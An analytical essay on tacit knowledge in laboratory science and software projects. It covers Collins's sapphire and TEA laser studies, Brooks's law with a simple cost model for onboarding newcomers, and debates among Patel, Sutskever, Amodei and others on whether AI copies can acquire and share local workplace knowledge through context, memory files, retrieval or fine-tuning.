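Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high *Q*. The Glasgow group then worked for three weeks on a crystal that Checkhov had left behind, tried twenty ways of hanging it and measured a *Q* of only 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them. They persisted because they had watched him work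 and trusted him. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week, including 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a *Q* above 10⁸. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Some of what Checkhov taught the Glasgow group could be written down in a few sentences. The group had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. He halved that time and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He also used fine Chinese silk instead of the group's steel piano wire.

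Other things were harder to write down. The thread needed a little grease where it touched the crystal, either lard or grease from the experimenter's own skin, and some people's skin was too dry. One physicist could judge by eye whether the band of grease on the crystal was sufficient, but could not say how much was needed. The leader of the Glasgow group thought the main lesson was patience. The group used to accept a reading that came out the same several times in a morning, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

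Braginsky and two colleagues had already published some of this. Their 1985 book mentioned pork fat at the points of contact and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. Collins points out that a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. An AI instance could read the book in seconds, but it would still have to work out that the drawing was meant literally.

Besides secrets and mismatched saliences, Collins lists things that have to be pointed out or demonstrated, habits whose importance neither side has noticed, and abilities that people cannot explain at all, such as forming sentences in their native language. Personal contact can pass on all of these. He found no abilities of the last kind passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general culture of physics. Most of what did pass counts as relational in his later classification.

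The Glasgow group needed about three weeks of direct contact, spread over a year, after repeatedly failing on its own. That suggests trained people can learn the craft fairly quickly when taught in person. Direct contact was not the only route, since an Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had independently reproduced the Russian result using tungsten wire.

Collins proposed that experimenters make two easy additions to their written reports: how many attempts their first success took, and how many they still need now that they are practised. A reader would then know how long to persevere before giving up. Laboratories could include the same figures in the notes they prepare for AI instances.

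### Judgement in weapons design

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the existing designers, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. The physics would survive in textbooks, but starting again would be closer to reinventing the weapons than to copying them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, names the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

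Part of their evidence comes from interviews at the two main American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, reports that designers were emphatic that computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement, even though some programs ran to a million lines. At most a few dozen people in the country had full experience of design, and the number was falling fast as they retired or left. These designers had some interest in appearing hard to replace, but they were also the only people who could know whether design still required human judgement.

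The historical evidence is weaker. The Soviet Union and Britain both began by trying to copy the first American bomb design, and took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Soviet designers had a detailed description from a spy. But as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the Soviets spent much of their time producing nuclear material in a country devastated by war, so the dates cannot show how much of the delay was due to missing skill. The British case doesn't fit a simple view that craft moves with people, because several British scientists had worked on the original and the copy still took longer. Perhaps each of them knew only the part of the work they had done themselves.

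### How typical the cases are

Collins chose the TEA laser deliberately, and said at the time that it was probably unusually suitable for illustrating his thesis. The field was too new for scientists to have learned much of its craft in their training, and much of the skill showed in visible objects. Decades later he told Physics Today that he had been lucky with the case. The sapphire measurement was also a hard case, since other laboratories had failed at it for years. Sociologists have little to study when readers can learn a technique from a paper in an afternoon. These cases show that missing craft can stop competent people for months or years, but not how often it does.

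The field studies also follow knowledge between separate laboratories, which were often rivals and sometimes in different countries. A newcomer who joins a laboratory with a working apparatus, by contrast, can watch it every day and ask the person at the next bench. None of the studies timed how long such newcomers take to become useful.

Experiments that depend on craft also tend to get easier to reproduce with time. Collins describes how an experiment becomes routine when people discover which details matter, when theory explains habits that nobody had noticed, when visits spread the skill, or when someone packages the method as a ready-made device. Two Canadian firms were already manufacturing TEA lasers when he published his first study. A research surge usually comes before much of this has happened.

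### Conversation that language models do not hear

Collins and Thorne extend the argument from apparatus to scientific judgement. They say that almost nothing has been written about an idea when it is new, and that specialists argue it out mainly in conversation (Collins and Thorne include emails between people who already know each other). Most new ideas are useless and are dropped. The rest gradually gain papers, agreed explanations and eventually a settled literature. Language models are trained on writing, so they have plenty of material on the late stages of this process but very little on the beginning, when researchers have to decide which ideas deserve their time.

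Collins and Thorne's main example is a competently written paper that gravitational-wave physicists chose to ignore. It criticized detectors in which the light travels through a vacuum, a design that physicists in the field had learned to take for granted during their training. They had also learned which journals to read. Collins compiled eight reasons for the rejection from the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field. One could try to turn some of them into rules, for instance by measuring how often a journal's authors cite one another. But someone would have to decide how much is too much, and Collins and Thorne admit that their own paper, which cites Collins heavily, might fail the test.

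They also doubt that statistics could replace this judgement. A rule that favoured whatever the literature already supports would reject every new idea, including the good ones. Physicists make exceptions, as when they gave some attention to Joseph Weber's claim that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed. Collins and Thorne suggest that physicists are especially likely to consider such an idea when they respect the person proposing it. Two of the physicists who rejected the fringe paper acknowledged that they might be missing a real insight.

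The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Collins and Thorne draw from it. It concerns one paper and a small group of readers. Five of the eight reasons are about the record or reputation of the author and the journal, and a model with a citation database could look up much of that, even if it did not know where physicists would draw the line. They also report no trial in which anyone asked a model to judge the paper.

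In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tested 20 models on a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the standard problem, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles the chance of winning the car by switching to the remaining box. In Collins and Thorne's version, the players had survived an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching, while all ten people who answered the same question considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Collins and Thorne had excluded four other people's replies, two for giving no reasons and two for disputing the standard solution. The models gave the familiar answer and missed a detail that changed the problem, which is a weakness in anything meant to do research. But the puzzle tests common sense more than laboratory craft, and those models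 are now well out of date.

Chuma and colleagues describe a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, in three dimensions. It came out in July 2026, and its discoverers found it with the Fable AI model, although no written discussion contained the answer. Collins and Thorne's conclusion that language models fail as soon as they meet new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing is therefore out of date.

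Collins and Thorne have a possible answer, because they make a large concession about sciences they call hypernormal. In these sciences, researchers agree so completely on methods and assumptions by the end of their doctorates that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles, limited only by time and resources. They give molecular biology as an example and see no reason why machines should not make valuable contributions there. Mathematics arguably qualifies in one respect, since mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. But if every success by a machine is taken to show that the field was hypernormal, no machine success could count against the theory. The theory needs an independent measure of how settled a field is, such as how often its specialists disagree about whether someone has done an experiment properly.

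This concession matters for research surges because Collins and Thorne expect the obstacle they describe to be smallest where a manager would most want to add a thousand workers, in a field with thousands of well-defined puzzles and little dispute over methods. Even there, discussion may lag behind results. Chuma and colleagues report the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that AI solutions often come from people who cannot answer questions about them, so fewer seminars and collaborations follow.

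### Replies to the argument from craft

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can hold tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. On his definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes an internal structure that causes the system's behaviour but is not written anywhere inside the system. Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Inputs that share a meaning must pass through a shared mechanism, so that, for example, one internal structure handles every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. Those inputs must also have some property in common that engages the mechanism.

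Davies thought that neural networks would fail the last condition, because a network represents the word "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the representations don't need to be identical. Language models give similar words similar numerical representations, and she argues that this is enough for the same mechanism to process them. She cites an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to differently worded questions about the tower and mostly left unrelated answers unchanged, which would be surprising if the model had memorised each sentence separately. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits did not always generalise, and other researchers later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked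 about as well, so the method may not reveal where a model stores a fact.

Budding's argument defeats the objection that a computer can hold only rules that someone has spelled out. It doesn't help much with the TEA laser, because countless books give the location of the Eiffel Tower, but the builders had none that gave the right length for the lead. Budding is concerned with how a model holds what it has learned, whereas Collins and Thorne are concerned with what it had the chance to learn. Her argument therefore doesn't narrow either the relational or the collective gap.

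A more practical reply is that much unwritten knowledge could be written down. This is convincing for relational knowledge. Someone could have recorded Checkhov's pumping times, and a later article on the TEA laser did give scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. According to Collins, an American laboratory trying to follow the article first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, and changed the material of its electrodes as a result. Readers of better documents evidently have fewer questions, but they still need someone to answer them. Chuma and colleagues distinguish knowledge that a new question can bring out from knowledge that is lost when someone tries to state it, like the skill of a pianist who falters when he attends to his fingers. Good records can supply only the first kind. They base the distinction on an artificial memory system, which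 they say contains nothing corresponding to collective knowledge.

Recording the laboratory's conversations goes further, because it could also capture some collective knowledge. Transcripts of a group's meetings would show a model which papers its members laugh at and whose results they trust. They would not supply the broader apprenticeship in physics that Collins and Thorne also think necessary. Collins and Thorne warn, too, that models which took in speech from everywhere would lose the boundaries that expert groups use to control who gets a hearing. A laboratory that recorded only its own meetings would keep those boundaries, but it would still miss whatever people do in silence. The leader of the Glasgow group told Collins that he and Checkhov "hardly needed to exchange words", so a transcript might have captured little of their most productive work. Scientists who hide their tricks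 from visitors may also avoid revealing them while being recorded.

Models may also already pick up collective knowledge from text. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that they can absorb implicit rules and cultural nuances from large amounts of text, and that they could help people put implicit ideas into words. This may well be true of cultures that write a great deal, but it is less likely to hold for a dozen specialists who settle most things in conversation. A direct test would be to give one instance a group's papers, give another the same papers plus a year of meeting transcripts, and compare how well each predicts which new work the group will take seriously.

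## A model of the cost of adding people or copies

One of the TEA laser's inventors lost a year of development work to teaching other laboratories. Software managers have a similar complaint about new programmers, and researchers have quantified the problem. A simple model based on their figures shows when newcomers slow a project down. Changing one of its assumptions shows how adding copies of an AI system could differ from adding people.

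### Brooks's law

In the 1960s Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's computers. When the project fell behind, he added programmers, and later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he stated what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

Brooks's explanation was that new people have to learn the work, and the people who teach them are the ones who were doing it. A larger team also spends more time on coordination. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate, so doubling a team from 20 to 40 people raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780.

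Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification". A writer in Communications of the ACM (2019) agrees that 36 people cannot do in a month what three can do in a year, but dismisses the law as an "old saw". QSM, a company that sells project-estimation tools, reports that projects with large teams did not on the whole take notably longer than average. This is weak evidence against the law, because those teams may have been large from the start.

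Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick used simulation to study how adding people affects a software project, basing their model on published research and 27 interviews with project managers in five organisations. In an example in Abdel-Hamid and Madnick (1988), *On the Portability of Quantitative Software Estimation Models*, hiring takes 40 working days and assimilation, the period in which a newcomer is on the project but below full productivity, takes another 80. Copying an AI model removes the hiring delay, but whether it also removes the assimilation delay is disputed.

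Abdel-Hamid and Madnick simulated the same project under different hiring policies. When managers became reluctant to hire once fewer than 180 working days remained, the project took 430 days and 3,795 person-days of work. When they hired freely until 60 days remained, it took 373 days and 4,322 person-days. When they fixed the team's size at the start, it took 488 days and 3,559 person-days. Late hiring therefore increased the total work but, contrary to Brooks's law, made the project finish sooner.

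The model's equations help explain this result. *Using System Dynamics in Business Simulation Training Games* (Han, 1997) lists them, citing Abdel-Hamid's 1984 doctoral thesis. In the model, a new hire produces half as much as an experienced colleague and takes up a fifth of one person's time in training, so the project gains a little from the day the newcomer arrives. A team of newcomers also makes twice as many errors per task as an experienced team.

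Communication is a bigger problem in these equations than training. It takes 6 per cent of working time in a team of 10, 24 per cent in a team of 20 and 54 per cent in a team of 30. At those rates, total output peaks at about 24 people and then falls, however well trained the members are. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick also simulated staff who split their time between two projects, so each project needed twice as many people. This raised the cost by 22 per cent, and communication accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase.

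*On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) reports that the simulation closely reproduced the history of a NASA software project. A satellite launch depended on the software, so managers hired heavily near the end. The project finished 60 working days late and took twice the planned effort, but the software had also grown by half, so we can't tell from this case whether the late hiring helped. The close fit is some reason to trust the model as a whole, but it doesn't confirm the individual training figures, which describe the software industry of the early 1980s.

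### How long developers take to become productive

Eighty working days is short compared with at least one measurement. In 2010 Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus found that developers took three years to become fluent at the central tasks of a big project. Both figures can be right, because a developer can be useful on routine tasks long before anyone trusts them with the central ones. The onboarding lag therefore depends on which tasks the project needs the newcomer to do.

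Zhou and Mockus (2014), in *Mining Micro-practices from Operational Data*, suggest why some of this takes so long. A project's everyday practices for coding, testing and sorting bug reports are usually undocumented or wrongly documented, and people learn them by doing the work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has more than 85 interdependent products, and someone has to match each bug report to the right one. Developers chose the wrong product 18 per cent of the time, and non-developers who helped with the sorting did so 29 per cent of the time. General programming skill probably explains some of that gap, but the developers' own error rate suggests that knowledge of Mozilla's products is hard to acquire.

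Zhou and Mockus also describe a program that learned from a project's past bug reports to flag likely mistakes. It worked for Gnome, a desktop system for Linux, but not for Mozilla, perhaps because Mozilla relies more on volunteers. A method that extracts local knowledge from one project's records may therefore fail on another's.

People who move within a company get up to speed about twice as fast as people who join from outside, according to a 2003 study cited in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Getting New Hires Up to Speed Quickly*. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about half of an outsider's lag would come from learning the organisation, which a new AI copy also has to do. The groups may differ in other ways, though, because a company already knows how well its internal candidates work.

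### Output while newcomers learn

Suppose that a project has *E* experienced staff and adds *N* newcomers. Count the output of one experienced person, working without interruption, as 1. During assimilation each newcomer works at a fraction *p* of full output, so together they produce *pN*. Each newcomer also takes up a share *m* of an experienced person's time, so the experienced staff produce *E* − *mN*. Adding the two gives:

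output during assimilation = *E* + (*p* − *m*)*N*

The project produced *E* before it expanded. Newcomers therefore reduce its output at first if *m* is larger than *p*, meaning they use up more work than they contribute.

If 20 experienced people take on 20 newcomers, with *p* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.25, output is 20 + (0.2 − 0.25) × 20 = 19. The project has twice as many people but produces 5 per cent less than before.

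If assimilation lasts 80 working days, the project falls 80 person-days behind where it would have been without the newcomers. Output then rises to 40 person-days a day, 20 more than without them, so the project catches up in four days. In this example, Brooks's law holds only if the deadline is less than 84 working days after the newcomers arrive. The delay in getting their full output is a much larger loss. Over the 80 days the project produces 1,520 person-days of work, whereas 40 fully productive people would have produced 3,200.

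The Shape of Code's blog post *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) gives a general rule that adding newcomers is worthwhile if the time left after their training is longer than the effort spent training each one divided by what that person later contributes per day. The example fits this rule if the newcomers' early work is subtracted from the effort of training them. Training each one then takes a net four person-days, and each later contributes one person-day per day, so the project needs at least four days after training to benefit. The post reports a search for data on how much effort training takes, which found none.

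Without such data, choosing different values can easily reverse the example's result. With the values in Abdel-Hamid's equations, *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.2, the same expansion immediately raises output from 20 to 26, before accounting for communication. If *p* starts at 0.2 and climbs steadily to 1, while *m* stays at 0.25, output is below its old level for only the first five of the 80 days.

A laboratory that keeps growing always has newcomers to teach. If it doubles every nine months, as Los Alamos did, about a quarter of its staff at any time will have arrived within the past 80 working days, ignoring departures. With *p* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.25, it would produce about 26 per cent less than the same number of experienced people for as long as that growth continued.

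The experienced staff also have limited time. At *m* = 0.25, 20 of them could teach at most 80 newcomers, and only by giving up all their other work. For this reason, Abdel-Hamid's equations limit a project to three new hires per experienced person. A reader of the Shape of Code post suggested sending all newcomers' questions to one experienced person so that the others can work undisturbed. If that person also wrote down the answers, later newcomers would have fewer questions.

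### Recording local knowledge once

In the formula above, each newcomer adds to the experienced staff's teaching time because people have to learn separately. AI copies may not need separate teaching. If an expert records each project's local knowledge once and every copy reads the record, then recording *S* distinct projects at *h* expert hours each takes *hS* hours, regardless of the number of copies.

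Suppose, again for illustration, that a company runs 200 copies and that recording a project takes 30 expert hours. If the copies share 10 projects, the recording takes 300 hours. If each copy has its own project, it takes 6,000 hours, the same as briefing every copy individually. The values in Abdel-Hamid's equations imply that each human newcomer takes 16 days of an experienced person's time, or 128 hours at eight hours a day. Two hundred newcomers would take 25,600 hours, no matter how few projects they shared.

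*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes an attempt to record local knowledge in this way at Yahoo. Bakal argues that AI agents and newly hired engineers both guess at conventions, get them wrong and need a senior engineer to correct them, which Bakal calls a tax on the senior engineers. Yahoo wrote 87 skills, or folders of instructions for agents. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. If each skill had taken ten hours to write, a figure chosen only for illustration, those engineers would have recovered the time in five weeks. The savings are the engineers' own estimates, so recovering the time could take longer.

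A record also needs upkeep. The Shape of Code post observes that project documents soon go out of date, because programmers discover problems as they write the code and nobody updates the documents. If experts spend *u* hours a week on each record for *W* weeks, the total time rises to *S*(*h* + *uW*). At two hours a week, upkeep takes more time than the original recording after 15 weeks. Copies could do some of the updating themselves, but someone may still have to check what they write.

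Even a good record leaves questions. The American laboratory that had a detailed article on the TEA laser still telephoned its authors. If each of *C* copies needs *q* hours of an expert's time besides the record, then:

expert hours = *S*(*h* + *uW*) + *qC*

The *qC* term grows with the number of workers, so it brings back the problem Brooks described. It also limits the size of a surge. Twenty experts working 40-hour weeks could give each of 200 copies at most four hours a week, even if they did nothing else.

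The table gives the illustrative cost in expert hours for 200 copies over 50 weeks.

| What the experts do | 10 shared projects | 200 separate projects |
|---|---|---|
| Brief each copy individually for 30 hours | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Record each project once, in 30 hours | 300 | 6,000 |
| Record each project and spend two hours a week on upkeep | 1,300 | 26,000 |
| Do all this and answer one hour of questions from each copy | 1,500 | 26,200 |

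Reading the record uses computing time instead of expert time, but copies have to do it repeatedly. In the equations that Han lists, an experienced employee stays for an average of 673 working days, so a project benefits from one person's training for more than two years. Even so, Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (1989) found that the rates at which staff leave, arrive and settle in can raise a simulated project's cost and duration by 40 per cent or more. An AI instance keeps what it has read only until its session ends, so using copies is like having very high staff turnover with very quick training.

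If 200 copies each start five sessions a day and read a 50,000-token record each time, they read 50 million tokens a day in total. The record also fills 5 per cent of a million-token context window. Bakal cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files of project instructions raised the cost of running agents by more than 20 per cent. A longer record may answer more questions, but every copy then has to read more material that is irrelevant to its task.

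### Predictions and omissions

The model predicts that going from 10 copies to 100 on a well-recorded project will take little extra expert time, while starting a new project will take much more. A company could check this by logging the hours its experts spend briefing and correcting copies. If those hours rise in proportion to the number of copies, recording has not removed the extra work for experts that Brooks described.

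From their first session, copies with an accurate record should also do better than copies without one, particularly on tasks that depend on the project's own conventions. The advantage should disappear when they move to a different project. If the record makes no difference, the copies may be able to work out the conventions from the code, or the record may be missing what they need. If the project changes and nobody updates the record, all the copies that use it should get worse together.

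The model has no term for knowledge that nobody can record. The Glasgow physicist who could judge the grease on a sapphire crystal by eye could not have written down the right amount, however many hours *h* allowed. On work that depends on such knowledge, better records should help only up to a point. The model also omits coordination, which was a larger burden than training in Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's simulation of part-time staff. Two hundred copies editing the same program could interfere with one another's work even if each knew the program perfectly.

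The formula also counts 200 copies as 200 separate workers, even though they have the same weights and read the same record. Suppose an instruction is ambiguous and each reader has a 10 per cent chance of misunderstanding it. If 200 people read it independently, about 20 would get it wrong, and the others would probably notice. If 200 copies all interpret it the same way, there is a 10 per cent chance that they all get it wrong and none of them notices. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because their tasks and outputs differ. However, once a person spots a mistake, a single correction to the record can reach every copy.

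## Can a copy learn a workplace, and can that learning be copied?

Written records can spare experts a lot of teaching, but people also learn a job by doing it. If an AI copy could also learn this way and pass on what it learned to other copies, a laboratory would go through most of the onboarding lag only once. Optimists and sceptics largely agree on how useful this would be, but they disagree about how well current models learn from their work and how much that matters.

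### Copying a worker who already knows the job

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined copying workers as "uploads", computer models of particular human brains that behave as the original people would. New copies would need no upbringing or professional training, so Hanson wrote that they would be "immediately ready" to work.

Hanson qualifies this in the same essay with the example of a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied. She keeps her job, so the copy has to find another, and every job is a little different. A fast upload could read the relevant books quickly, but in most jobs people learn mainly by watching and working with colleagues. Hanson thought much faster hardware might not be worth its cost while those colleagues were ordinary humans. An AI copy that depends on human staff for answers has the same problem.

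Copying saves the most money when many copies need the same training. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says an upload's wage would cover the cost of its computer, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two uploads to compete for the work. If training costs $1 million, it adds $1,000 per copy when a thousand copies need it, but the full $1 million when only one does.

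Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, assumed for simplicity that copies could not merge again after having different experiences. In one of his examples, a plumber starts each day by splitting into a thousand copies. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor remembers only his own job, so anything the other 999 learned is lost.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, drops that assumption in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* quoted the essay in January 2025. Patel imagines Google with a million AI engineers as good as its best human ones, with their "tacit knowledge intact". Google could afford to train them in every system it uses because the cost would be spread over so many copies. It could also copy whole teams that worked well together. A central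 AI would send out specialised copies to work and take back what they learned, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that a superintelligent AI would start work as a learner. He compared it to a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows very little and sets out to become a programmer or a doctor. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, then described instances learning every job at once and pooling what they learned, and called this Sutskever's own vision. Sutskever didn't dispute that, and said very rapid economic growth was possible.

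Sutskever was less enthusiastic about copying itself. He expected diminishing returns from literal copies of himself, because research benefits from people who think differently. He also expected AI companies to specialise, because once one company had spent heavily on learning a field, its rivals would have little reason to learn it again. Patel objected that a single company could put an instance into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his intuition was strongly against it.

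### Patel's case for a new bottleneck

Patel is also one of the best-known sceptics about current models. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for producing his podcast. He asked them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but he found no comparable way to improve a model. He concluded that people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build context, examine their failures and improve with practice.

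He compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who get one attempt each. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends that student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played. Nobody learns the saxophone by reading instructions, however good they become. Polanyi's cyclist example makes much the same point.

Patel found that models learn within a session. After he rewrote several paragraphs of an essay, a model began to make good suggestions, but the next session started without any of that understanding. Summaries preserved only part of it. Claude Code would often undo a program improvement that he and the model had worked hard to make, because the session summary left out the reason for it.

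Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner conversation with a biologist whose work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the dinner replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that nobody would gain by building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. People learn such things from feedback and experience, and he sees no robust and efficient way for current models to do so.

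Patel can hold both views because they concern different systems. His essay on automated firms assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can, including learning a job. In December he wrote that such an AI would be much easier to onboard than a new employee. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and absorb the skills of the AI workers already there, and the employer would not risk a bad hire. He thinks current models cannot yet acquire enough of those skills to have much to share.

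He also expects diminishing returns from pooling. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see almost nothing new. This is plausible for general consulting skills, but those consultants would learn almost nothing about the filing system of a firm where none of them had worked. Pooling across the economy would give a new copy better general training, but it would still have to learn most of the local knowledge. A research surge would benefit more from pooling among copies in the same laboratory.

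### Replies to Patel

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Patel has not tried hard enough. He suggests giving a model edited examples of earlier work at the start of each session. A comment in a program's code could explain why an improvement was made, so that the model would see the reason before removing anything. In response to Patel's saxophone analogy, he says that a person teaching an AI can send in the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as necessary. Mowshowitz also points out that training people is expensive, since many employees do not earn a profit for their employer for years, and that few companies have invested as much in training an AI system for a job.

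The code comment is a good answer to Patel's example of a lost improvement, because it takes only one line. Mowshowitz is less convincing about an editor's taste. He thinks a solution might need ten tricks working together and a team to develop them, but someone who hires an editor expects the editor to do most of the learning.

Mowshowitz quotes another reply, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, about reinforcement learning, which is training that changes a model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Patel considers it too unlike human learning to do the same job. Greenblatt's best guess is that people learn at work in a similar way, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but he regards both as differences of degree and says both are improving.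 For Patel's podcast tasks, he expects simple fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) with a little reinforcement learning to be enough.

The number of examples a learner needs matters a great deal in a laboratory. If an experiment gives one result a week, a learner that needs five results is ready in five weeks, while one that needs a hundred takes almost two years. Extra copies would shorten the wait only if the laboratory could run more experiments.

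Greenblatt also thinks that something other than learning on the job holds models back on many useful tasks. In mid-2025 he wrote that models working alone on software could not match people who had three hours for the task, usually because the models managed the work badly or became confused. People can learn little about a workplace in three hours, so long experience there cannot fully explain their advantage. Sutskever is similarly concerned that models generalise far less reliably than people do. If models mainly lack judgement, better general training would help more than better briefings, and every copy would receive the improvement at once.

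Judgement and local knowledge are hard to separate, however. The biologist uses judgement to recognise a macrophage, but part of that judgement may come from experience with her own laboratory's slides. The gravitational-wave physicists who ignored a competently written paper also used judgement they had learned from their community. One way to tell the two apart is to give a model all the relevant local knowledge and see whether it still fails.

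Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most direct case against a new bottleneck in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said a new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads it into its context window and has what it needs. He added that Claude Code users seldom complained that the model hadn't worked at their company for a year, and that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code. He described learning within the context window as similar to human learning on the job, but a little weaker and more short-term. A person would need days or weeks to read a million words, which is about 67 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

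Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory, which many other jobs lack. His point is particularly strong for laboratory research, where a copy may learn from a laboratory's programs how to process the data but not why the staff stopped trusting an instrument. Zhou and Mockus found that even in software, the written record is often missing or wrong. Amodei was also describing a product that his company sells, although he is well placed to know what its customers complain about.

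### How copies can acquire and share local knowledge

There are six main ways to supply local knowledge to AI copies.

| Method | What it stores | How other copies get it | Main cost | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | The text and the model's calculations on it, for one session | Each copy reads the documents | Computing time and memory | The documents leave something out, or the model overlooks it |
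| Memory files | Notes | They open the same files | Writing, checking and rereading | The notes omit reasons or go out of date |
| Search | Documents outside the model | They search the same collection | Keeping the collection current | A copy does not know that it should search |
| Duplicating a session | The history, and sometimes the calculations | They start from the duplicate | Memory and space in the context window | Duplicates repeat the original's mistakes |
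| Fine-tuning | Changes to the weights | They load the changed weights | Examples, training and testing | The model forgets, or has too few examples |
| Merging lessons | Pooled notes or new weights | They load the pooled version | Repeated collection, training and testing | Lessons conflict, or false ones spread |

When a model reads a document, each layer of its network calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model looks for the keys that best match what it is working on and draws mainly on their values. The operator keeps these lists in a store, the KV cache (for "key-value"), so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. The memory needed is:

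bytes = 2 × *L* × *d* × *b* × *n*

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* the length of each key or value, *b* the number of bytes per number and *n* the number of tokens. Suppose a model has 80 layers, keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, and 2 bytes per number. A 50,000-token project record then takes about 16 gigabytes, and a million tokens take about 330 gigabytes.

Patel suggested to Amodei that six months of experience might fill 10 million or even 100 million tokens, and said that users already see models perform worse with very long contexts. Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem, mainly one of storing and moving the cache. He said the drop in performance may occur when a company trains a model on short contexts and then offers long ones.

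Memory files are much smaller, people can read and correct them, and they remain usable when a company replaces its model. *When Memories Get Good* proposes using long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation together instead of changing the weights. But notes can leave out the reason for a change, as Patel found with summaries.

Search lets a laboratory use far more material than would fit in a context window. Researchers at Meta introduced one method, retrieval-augmented generation, in 2020. It keeps the documents in an external database. Typically, software splits them into passages and gives each passage a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the software gives it a list of numbers too, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the context window. One new document can then help every copy, but each copy still has to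 ask the right question, as visitors to the TEA laser laboratories did.

Duplicating a session comes closest to Hanson's copied worker. If the operator has kept the KV cache, the duplicates don't have to process the history again. Duplicates on the same machine can share one stored copy of the cache, and each then adds its own work.

The cache is useful only to the model that produced it, because a model with different weights would calculate different keys and values. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* asks what would happen to learning on the fly when "the model resets every two months". A laboratory that kept the full text of its sessions could give it to the new model, but would have to use compute to process it again.

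Fine-tuning can teach skills that are hard to describe, provided that someone can supply examples. Its main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model already knew. Developers can reduce this by mixing old examples with the new ones. They can also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is a table of weights with *d* rows and *d* columns, LoRA trains a tall, narrow table *B*, with *r* columns, and a short, wide table *A*, with *r* rows. The model then uses:

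*W* + *BA*

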